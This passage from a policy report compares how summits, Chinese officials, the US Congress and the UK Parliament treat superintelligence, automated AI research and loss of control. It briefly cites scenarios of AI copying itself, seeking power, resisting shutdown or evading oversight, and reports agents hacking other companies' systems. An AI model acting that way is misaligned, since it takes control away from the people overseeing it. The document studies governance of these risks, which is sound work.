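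The summit in Barbados also showed why a world agreement would have to cover more than superintelligence. Its participants backed an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the document they issued, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of computer chips. Lack of access to the technology is already a problem for countries with no AI companies. These countries also have no laboratories to inspect, so their signatures on a safety agreement matter mainly for the pressure they add.

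Scientists have been more direct than diplomats. The UN set up a panel of 40 experts under Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes the panel's June 2026 warning of catastrophic harm from AI, with or without misuse. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its second edition, from February 2026, discusses loss of control at length. In one of several scenarios it treats as plausible, AI begins to speed up AI research and progress accelerates dramatically by 2030. The report also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may choose bad measures if they act before the evidence is in and may be too late if they wait.

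Governments help choose the experts for such reports, so ministers cannot easily claim they were uninformed. But the experts write independently, and the *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations. A country can nominate a contributor without accepting the findings.

The main texts compare as follows.

| | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Who is responsible | Trigger for action | Money and staff | Who is bound |
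|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration, November 2023** | No | Partly: "issues of control" | Developers, in general terms | None | None | Nobody |
| **EU AI Act (2024) and code of practice (2025)** | Yes, in the code | Yes, in the code | Developers, under the European Commission | Computing power used in training; risk tiers that companies set | No sum in the code | Developers that sell in the EU |
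| **Call for Control, September 2026** | No | Partly: AI must stay under human control | Companies, governments and UN members | "Capability thresholds", undefined | None | Nobody |
| **Paris Call, November 2026** | No | Yes | Developers and policymakers | None | None | Nobody in law |
| **British statement, November 2026** | Yes | Yes | Cabinet committee; AI Security Institute | None | £500 million, shared with cyber defence | No AI developer |

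### Studies that code many documents at once

A few prominent documents may be unrepresentative, so some researchers classify documents in bulk. They write a list of categories, have people or language models label each document, and count the labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used language models to label hundreds of documents by the kinds of risk they cover. The documents came from AGORA, a collection of mostly American AI laws and policies maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

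This method is good at revealing broad neglect. If hundreds of laws deal with privacy and almost none with AI that resists shutdown, labelling errors are unlikely to explain the difference. Small counts are less reliable, because even a low error rate can produce more false matches than real ones. If 10 out of 1,000 documents discuss loss of control, a model that finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 will report about 29. Roughly two thirds of those will be mistakes, even though the model classifies about 98% of all the documents correctly. A study's overall accuracy is therefore of little use for judging small counts without the error rate for the particular category.

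A keyword search for "control" can wrongly count documents that use the word for something other than preventing AI from escaping human direction. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, published by the UK technology department (DSIT) in April 2026, uses it to mean national influence over a technology that other countries dominate. Guterres used "human control" to mean that people should make the decision to kill in war.

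The categories can mislead as much as the errors do. The MIT initiative's scheme has a category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, which fits loss of control fairly well. It has no separate category for automated AI research, which it puts under "dangerous capabilities" along with weapons development, persuasion and hacking. A government could score well in that category by legislating repeatedly on AI and bioweapons, without ever considering the feedback loop in automated AI research.

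Counting also gives every document the same weight unless the researchers correct for it. The Paris Call is on at least three government websites, and the French and Dutch copies include verification among the urgent priorities while the Canadian one leaves it out. Careless researchers would record three mentions of loss of control from the Paris Call, which binds nobody, and only one from the EU code.

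## What is known about China's view

Arguments for racing to superintelligence and arguments for restraint both depend on a guess about what Beijing believes. Thompson (2026) describes in *How China Thinks About AI* a common argument that America ought to slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson often heard people around the AI industry defend American strategy this way just after saying they were no experts on China. The case for restraint has a similar gap. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that it depends on China becoming "properly scared".

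Proof that Beijing was aware of the danger would not settle whether it would choose restraint. Katzke and Futerman expect informed states to prefer restraint. But Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently.

### Three readings

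In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote of what China could do "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which assumes that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet recognized AGI's importance. Some of the best evidence for this came in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, held a study session on AI. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Helen Toner noted that the official summary didn't mention AGI, superintelligence, or even large language models. The invited lecturer was an older-style AI researcher who worked on computer vision.

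On another reading, China's leaders know about AGI but see AI mainly as something to spread through the economy. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in the same forum that Beijing thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese view treats AI like electricity, a comparison Narayanan and Kapoor also make.

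The remaining reading is that the leadership takes both AGI and loss of control seriously. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* supports the claim about AGI, arguing that the Party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and thinks each helps the other. Evidence that the leadership takes loss of control seriously has to come from what officials have written about risk.

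### Xi and the Politburo

Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. His remarks appear in Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, told DigiChina that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented. The summary also has a whole paragraph on safety, while such documents usually have only a sentence or two. But Xi did not describe any specific danger, and most of the summary is about chips, software, talent and industry.

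Wagner and Zhou add that the National Emergency Response Plan, revised in February 2025, refers to mechanisms similar to those Xi requested. AI therefore seems to have been part of the state's ordinary emergency planning before the Politburo met. This is weak evidence of preparedness for superintelligence, since the government could use an early-warning system to detect fraud or power cuts.

Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that made four points, one of them about risk. The official English text, Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), calls for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end of the Chinese text, Xi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control need improving. The speech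 does not mention AGI, superintelligence or AI that does AI research. Much of it is about growth, open-source technology and help for developing countries. Xi wants AI to advance "with both speed and stability", but does not discuss what to do if both are not possible.

### The regulator's frameworks

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces Chinese regulators' concern about loss of control to the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework leaves open the possibility that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

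The September 2025 revision added an earlier step to this scenario, in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The leap resembles an intelligence explosion, but according to Reuters, the framework doesn't attribute it to AI taking over AI research.

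The regulator and other agencies then issued guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks and say that users should keep the final decision. They are stronger evidence of the government's view than any speech, because they show that the concern affects its decisions. But they seem aimed at everyday failures, such as an agent making unapproved purchases. An automated researcher inside a company is a different problem, because its user is also its developer.

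### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence burst"

The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

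Translators disagree about 智能爆发. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, translates it as "intelligence explosion" but notes that some Chinese readers understand a looser "intelligence burst". The more literal term for "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (Yu, 2026), a column on the Chinese news site Sina, uses that term for automated researchers doing ten years' work in one year or less. If Qing Yuan meant only a surge of progress in AI, Qing Yuan's article does not describe a feedback loop.

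However, Qing Yuan also writes that advanced agents already show "continuous self-evolution", and Yu gives "self-evolution" as another name for recursive self-improvement. So Qing Yuan may well have had the feedback loop in mind, although the article never explains how it would work. The warning about loss of control is clear in either translation.

The same post reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others see it as the journal's own opinion. The statement was one sentence in a long article, between a passage on autonomous weapons and one on the gap between rich and poor countries. But Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated it word for word on the journal's website eleven days later, so it was not a slip.

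The article's remedies are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants safety "red lines", but also room for industry to experiment. Because the great powers distrust each other, the article suggests they start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not propose slowing down. A July commentary on the same website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), takes a similar position. It treats loss of control as a real risk, blames lax American policy, and rules out refusing to develop AI.

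### "Safe" or "secure", and two kinds of "controllable"

The common Chinese term 安全 is also ambiguous, because it can mean safety or security. In CSET's translation of the 2025 session, Xi asks for the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI, but DigiChina had translated the same phrase in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable". The first suggests concern about how models behave, while the second could equally refer to protection from hackers.

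Xi also asked for AI software and hardware that are 自主可控, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable". DigiChina's editor explains that this means freedom from troublesome dependence on foreigners, so the phrase is about American chips, not about controlling autonomous AI, as the English might suggest. Xi's closing passage uses a different word, 失控, which does mean "loss of control".

### The six questions

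| | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Who is responsible | Trigger for action | Money and staff | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Politburo study session, April 2025** | No | Partly: AI must be controllable | Nobody named | None | None for safety | Nobody in law |
| **Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026** | No | Yes | Countries in general | None | None for safety | Nobody in law |
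| ***Qiushi* article, November 2026** | Partly: "self-evolution" of agents | Yes, including a threat to human survival | Countries and international bodies | "Red lines", undefined | None | Nobody |

The answers in the first two rows are empty partly because of the type of text. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that study sessions signal Xi's preferences to officials and industry, who then have to work out the details. Qing Yuan calls Xi's July remarks a "guide to action". A vague sentence from Xi may therefore lead to more action than one from a Western leader. For example, officials supplied details in the May guidelines, which put duties on developers. More may follow, since Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

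The three texts set no triggers for action, which is harder to excuse. If a Chinese company automated most of its research next spring, an official could not tell from these texts that it was time to act.

### AI Plus and the export controls

China's main plan for AI, "AI Plus", aims to put the technology to use. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025 with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and the current Five-Year Plan promises to deepen and expand it. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of expert essays in another Party magazine, Hongqi Wengao, includes one that calls AI a "production tool", dismisses the idea of AI as mysterious "digital life", and warns that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. Five months later, *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival, so the Party's own magazines have published different views of the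 risk.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that Beijing cares mainly about adoption, because a government that believed in AGI might behave in much the same way. The essay concedes that China still depends on foreign high-end training chips, and names electricity, factories and data among its advantages. That gives China good reason to emphasise adoption, whatever its leaders expect from AGI. They may also think that countries would benefit from AGI by adopting it widely once it existed.

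The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026 are similarly ambiguous. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but not from serving foreign customers through a website or app. The controls show that Beijing considers advanced AI worth guarding, but its motive could be to protect an industry, and restricting exports would not stop a company from losing control of a model at home.

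### Ministries, companies and academics

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Xi may be less worried about this. CSET's introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), on internet censorship, judges that he sees AI more as an aid to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

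Chinese companies talk about AGI far more freely than ministers do. In January 2026, researchers and executives from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The companies' ambitions are poor evidence of what the Politburo thinks, as OpenAI's plans were of what Congress thought in 2025.

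Academics give the plainest warnings. Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports that Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum there in July that AI could replace humans and drive them extinct. Zeng is not a minister, but in January the Party's main newspaper had published Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue on why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. In February, the state-owned China Daily published the commentary *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*. The subject is therefore not taboo, but by September the Party-run Global Times was attacking Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic, so advice to go slowly is apparently less welcome from an American competitor.

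### The CNAS assessment

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers four ways of interpreting China's approach to AGI and concludes that the approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. It says AGI is "moving up the priority list" of Beijing's AI policy but is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. These conclusions are CNAS's interpretation of mixed evidence. Its analysis of how AGI would affect the US-China rivalry assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, and relies on what CNAS calls "informed speculation".

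CNAS also argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to apply it at a reasonable cost. If Chinese leaders agree, AI Plus is a sensible way to prepare for AGI, and its emphasis on adoption does not show that they have overlooked AGI.

The official texts are also mixed. The regulator had already described loss of control by early 2025. It was still reasonable then to think that Beijing was not paying attention to AGI, but the *Qiushi* article makes that claim very hard to defend now. There is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state take loss of control seriously. The evidence that its leaders are aiming for AGI, let alone superintelligence, is weaker and depends more on who is interpreting it. There is also little sign that they expect automated research to bring either one quickly.

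American officials can ask their Chinese counterparts for China's view. Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS wants AGI on the agenda. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary said they also wanted to keep people involved in military decisions. China's brief account of the talks adds little, according to jacquesthibs. A rule about military decisions would not restrict automated research in either country.

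## What legislators and officials have said and proposed

Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament have described the danger of superintelligence more bluntly than most of their governments' documents do. Some have written bills to ban superintelligence, but none of the bills has become law. Congress has enacted one provision on AGI, which only requires the Pentagon to study the subject and plan its own use of AI.

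### A call to race

The first prominent proposal was to build AGI sooner. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that this was the top of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", a definition close to that of superintelligence.

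A commission working for Congress recognised two years ago how valuable AGI might be. It recommended getting AGI first but included no plan for keeping control of it. It also gave little evidence that Beijing was racing towards AGI. The commission can only advise, so nobody had to respond.

### What Washington believed in 2025

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, was more cautious than the headline of his New York Times interview with Ezra Klein, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming." He said he expected extraordinarily capable systems during President Trump's second term, but he wasn't sure they would be able to do almost any mental task a person can. When Klein pressed him on what the government had planned for the effect on jobs, Buchanan offered few specifics.

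The interview is good evidence that one senior official believed in something like AGI, but it provides little evidence that anyone had a plan. Buchanan had just left office and was partly defending his record, so he had a reason to present the Biden administration as well informed.

In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, said there that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. That same month, the unnamed adviser cited by Yudkowsky and Soares reported that members of Congress generally didn't believe companies that said they were building it. The adviser allowed for exceptions, and a member who speaks up at a hearing about AI is likely to be one.

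Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official who testified at that hearing, has said that people in Washington take the prospect less seriously than people in Silicon Valley do. Beall now lobbies on AI, which gives him an interest in telling politicians that they are behind, but his account agrees with Toner's testimony from the year before.

### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Congress went further in its annual defence act, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, ordered the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the deputy defence secretary and the deputy to the country's top military officer. The other members, described as "top brass" in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), include the second-ranking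 officers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and consider how people could override AI used in military operations. This suggests that some legislators took AGI seriously enough to have very senior officers spend time on it. It is less clear that Congress as a whole did. In a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the same act, many of them about adopting AI faster. Congress also treats the defence act as a bill it must pass every year, so a member can vote for it without having a view on AGI.

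The provision does not define AGI, so the committee could conclude that AGI is decades away or nearly here, depending on the definition it chooses. The provision also does not mention AI that does AI research, although the committee may add technologies to its list. The committee's work covers the use of AI by the Pentagon and foreign adversaries, and it would have no right to know if an American company automated all of its research.

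The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, twelve days before the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day period ends. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If that part discusses automated research, it will be some of the best evidence so far of what senior American defence officials expect.

### A bill for compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much stronger measure in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that refused could not release the system and would pay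 at least $1 million a day.

Unlike the White House documents now in force, the bill addresses automated research. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to report the test results to Congress, including findings on "automated AI development capabilities". The secretary would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. A developer's duties could begin when it takes steps to start a training run, so the Energy Department could ask about a system long before customers saw it.

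The bill bars a release only if the developer has stayed out of the programme or withheld information. A company that took part and did badly could still release its system. Congress would learn of the danger but would have to pass another law to act on it.

The definitions would also cause problems. To count as superintelligence, a system must be able to operate independently for long periods, match or exceed humans in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that might escape human control. This is closer to AGI with an added dangerous ability than to AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is far looser and covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that replied in English after its operator told it to use French would qualify. If testers counted such errors together with attempts to prevent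 a shutdown, the total would be useless as a warning.

The computing threshold would also go out of date. Chan and colleagues assume that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, nine months from now, a system that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take only a quarter as many, and its developer would no longer have any duties under the bill. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to enact it.

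The bill provides no money and has made little progress. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence as a subcommittee chair to get the committee to consider the bill, but opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. The committee had not acted as of June, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*.

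### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited cases that summer of AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would direct the government to seek similar bans abroad.

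*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before the bill itself, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition would make AGI illegal as well. Press accounts of the finished bill describe a system that *exceeds* human ability, so the sponsors may have raised the threshold.

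The bill's most important clause for an intelligence explosion would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" characteristic. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that there are six, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include deceiving people and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The ban extends to systems that a company uses only internally, so on paper it covers the private use of automated researchers that the EU's law may miss.

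Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the ban would apply to AI that already exists. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI", and Anthropic's figure of 26% for August also supports the objection. The bill sets no percentage at which a system has the capacity to automate research, so prosecutors and companies would have to argue over which systems qualify. A threshold such as half of the labour of machine learning researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, would be easier to apply but still hard to measure.

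The sponsors might not mind if the ban covered the strongest current models, because they want to pause advanced AI. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a ban on possession could affect businesses that only use a model as well as those that build one. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason.

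Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". A milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, appeared on the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs. Common Dreams reports that this bill, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents.

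Every bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Casar is already planning for the next Congress. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) a day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. He then proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. Drafting a bill in response to a measurement of AI research is much of what Chan and colleagues want governments to do. But the longer bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so most of the skinny bill still has to be written.

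| | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Who is responsible | Trigger for action | Money and staff | Who is bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon steering committee** | No | Partly: must assess whether people could override AI | Two senior defence officials | None | No set sum | The Pentagon | Law until the end of 2027 |
| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill** | Yes, as something to test for | Yes, defined very broadly | Energy secretary | Computing power used in training | None | Developers of the largest models | In committee in June 2026 |
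| **Sanders-Casar bill** | Yes, banned | Yes | A new department | Any one of six traits | A new department | Companies and individuals | Introduced in September 2026 |

The two bills answer more of the six questions than any White House text, but they are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole thinks, because any member can introduce a bill and most bills fail. A sponsor may also want publicity or a bargaining position. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if the ban failed, it showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. Fortune noted that possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing to release their own AI plans. Such plans are evidence of what politicians think voters want, which may affect future laws more than what the politicians privately expect.

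Blackburn's support for compulsory testing is somewhat stronger evidence of belief because it could hurt her politically. She is a Republican, and a Republican administration would rather let companies regulate themselves.

### The House of Lords debates a moratorium

In Britain, the unelected House of Lords has discussed the subject most openly. In January and early February 2026 it held two short debates and two sets of questions about superintelligence or the control of advanced AI.

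On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He pointed to the Warnock committee, which recommended a 14-day limit on research with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. He thought Britain could again settle a moral question before the technology arrived.

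Ten members spoke besides the minister. None denied that superintelligence would be dangerous, but only about half wanted a moratorium. Lord Strasburger gave the clearest account of an intelligence explosion, in which a system designs better and better successors until people can no longer intervene in time. He thought a moratorium and binding international regulation were the only hope. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, would have liked a moratorium but saw no chance of one while President Trump was in office. In the meantime, she wanted to require researchers to tell the government what they were working on.

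Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested that the government consult on giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law and on requiring companies to give it access to their models. This is more practical than a moratorium because one country can do it alone. Compulsory access would also have dealt with Anthropic's reported withholding of a model from the institute in September.

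Lord Markham, a Conservative, gave the most hostile speech. He feared that a pause would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first, and argued that superintelligence would need fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide. Training today's leading models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and far beyond a terrorist group's means, although cheaper methods could eventually change that. He was also objecting to a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked about an international one.

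The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not take up the idea of a moratorium. She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it, for example in finance or broadcasting. That approach would not cover a company using AI only to build better AI, because this use has no customer and often no sector regulator. She also told the House that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that one of its priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that she had made the same point three days earlier and called human control of AI one of the most pertinent questions about superintelligence.

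A few days later another minister, Lord Leong, told the House that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). Ministers therefore knew of these forecasts ten months before the prime minister's warning about AI that builds itself. Lloyd said she could not speculate about legislation before the government announced it, so her silence on new laws does not show that officials had rejected them.

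By September the government was raising the subject itself. The minister for AI, Narayan, told Parliament that people's ability to understand and control AI systems must advance along with the systems' capabilities (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). A week later the government rejected a call from more than 70 MPs and peers for the prime minister to support the MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. It replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In Britain, a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects Sobel's bill and the American one to growing fear of systems escaping human control.

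### The campaign behind the British debate

Much of this activity stems from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. By its own count, ControlAI has briefed over 150 British parliamentarians since November 2024. It also organised a public statement that more than 100 of them support, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The statement asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

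That is a milder demand than a ban, so signing does not imply support for Sobel's bill. Parliamentarians can also sign without voting against their party, giving up money for another cause or even making a speech. Someone who mainly cares about deepfakes or jobs could support binding regulation for that reason and accept the sentence about superintelligence along with it.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports 125 signatories in May 2026, fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. The others are not necessarily opposed, because many may never have received a briefing or may refuse on principle to sign campaign statements. Because ControlAI lists only the people who agreed with it, the list is evidence that concern exists in every major party but poor evidence of how common that concern is.

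The evaluation describes how the campaign works. ControlAI mostly approached parliamentarians who had not asked to hear from it, and briefed those who agreed to meet. It also has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meeting a politician seems to be much more persuasive than writing to one. (If so, a rival group with as many staff might win signatures for the opposite view.)

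The campaign's influence shows in the debates. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping to prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January, Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it for its support. The speakers used a small number of quotations. Lord Goldsmith and Lord Clement-Jones, in different debates, both cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Goldsmith warned of being left "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and three weeks later Foster warned of "scrambling with retroactive fixes". Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because the House had already heard them.

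Ten speeches that draw on the same briefing are not ten independent judgements of the evidence, though using a briefing does not make the speakers insincere. Politicians rely on outside briefings about most technical subjects, and Fairfax had been interested in the dangers of AI since his twenties. The sceptics in the debates are useful because they offer judgements independent of the briefing. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought there was a great deal of hype about AGI and that language models alone might never reach it. Tarassenko discussed the question with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute before concluding that a moratorium could not be enforced.

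ControlAI has also drafted a bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. The evaluation describes an amendment in the House of Commons as the first time that Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. The House had not yet debated the amendment when the evaluation appeared, so "considered" overstates what had happened. A campaign's supporters can easily mistake a proposal on the agenda for one that Parliament is likely to adopt.

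### The missing survey

There appears to be no good survey of how many national legislators, their staff or senior officials expect an intelligence explosion. For a useful one, researchers would draw a random sample from a complete list of, for example, congressional aides who work on technology, and publish the exact questions and the response rate.

That share matters because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 officials, of whom 200 take superintelligence seriously. If 60% of those 200 reply but only 15% of the other 800 do, the researchers receive 120 answers from each group. They would report that half of officials take the risk seriously, when only one in five do.

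The wording of the question also matters, because an official worried only about fraud and job losses would say yes to "Are you concerned about advanced AI?" A better question would ask how likely it is that AI will take over most AI research within three years, and what the official's department would do differently if it happened. The answers would show what the official believes and whether there is a plan, and an official who had never considered the matter would find it hard to bluff on the second part.

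Gladstone AI, a company that briefs American officials about AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for its 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project*. They included former intelligence officers, special forces operators, staff of leading AI companies and people who build data centres. The report argues that an American project to build superintelligence would be badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage.

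Gladstone chose its interviewees for their expertise in security, so they can explain how somebody might break into a data centre, which no poll of Congress would reveal. But most of them were not the legislators or officials who would have to decide what to do about an intelligence explosion. Gladstone did not ask a random sample a standard set of questions, so its 100 conversations cannot show what percentage of the government is aware of the risk. Gladstone also wants Washington to take the danger more seriously, and people who shared that aim had more reason to agree to an interview.

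## Offices, staff and legal powers

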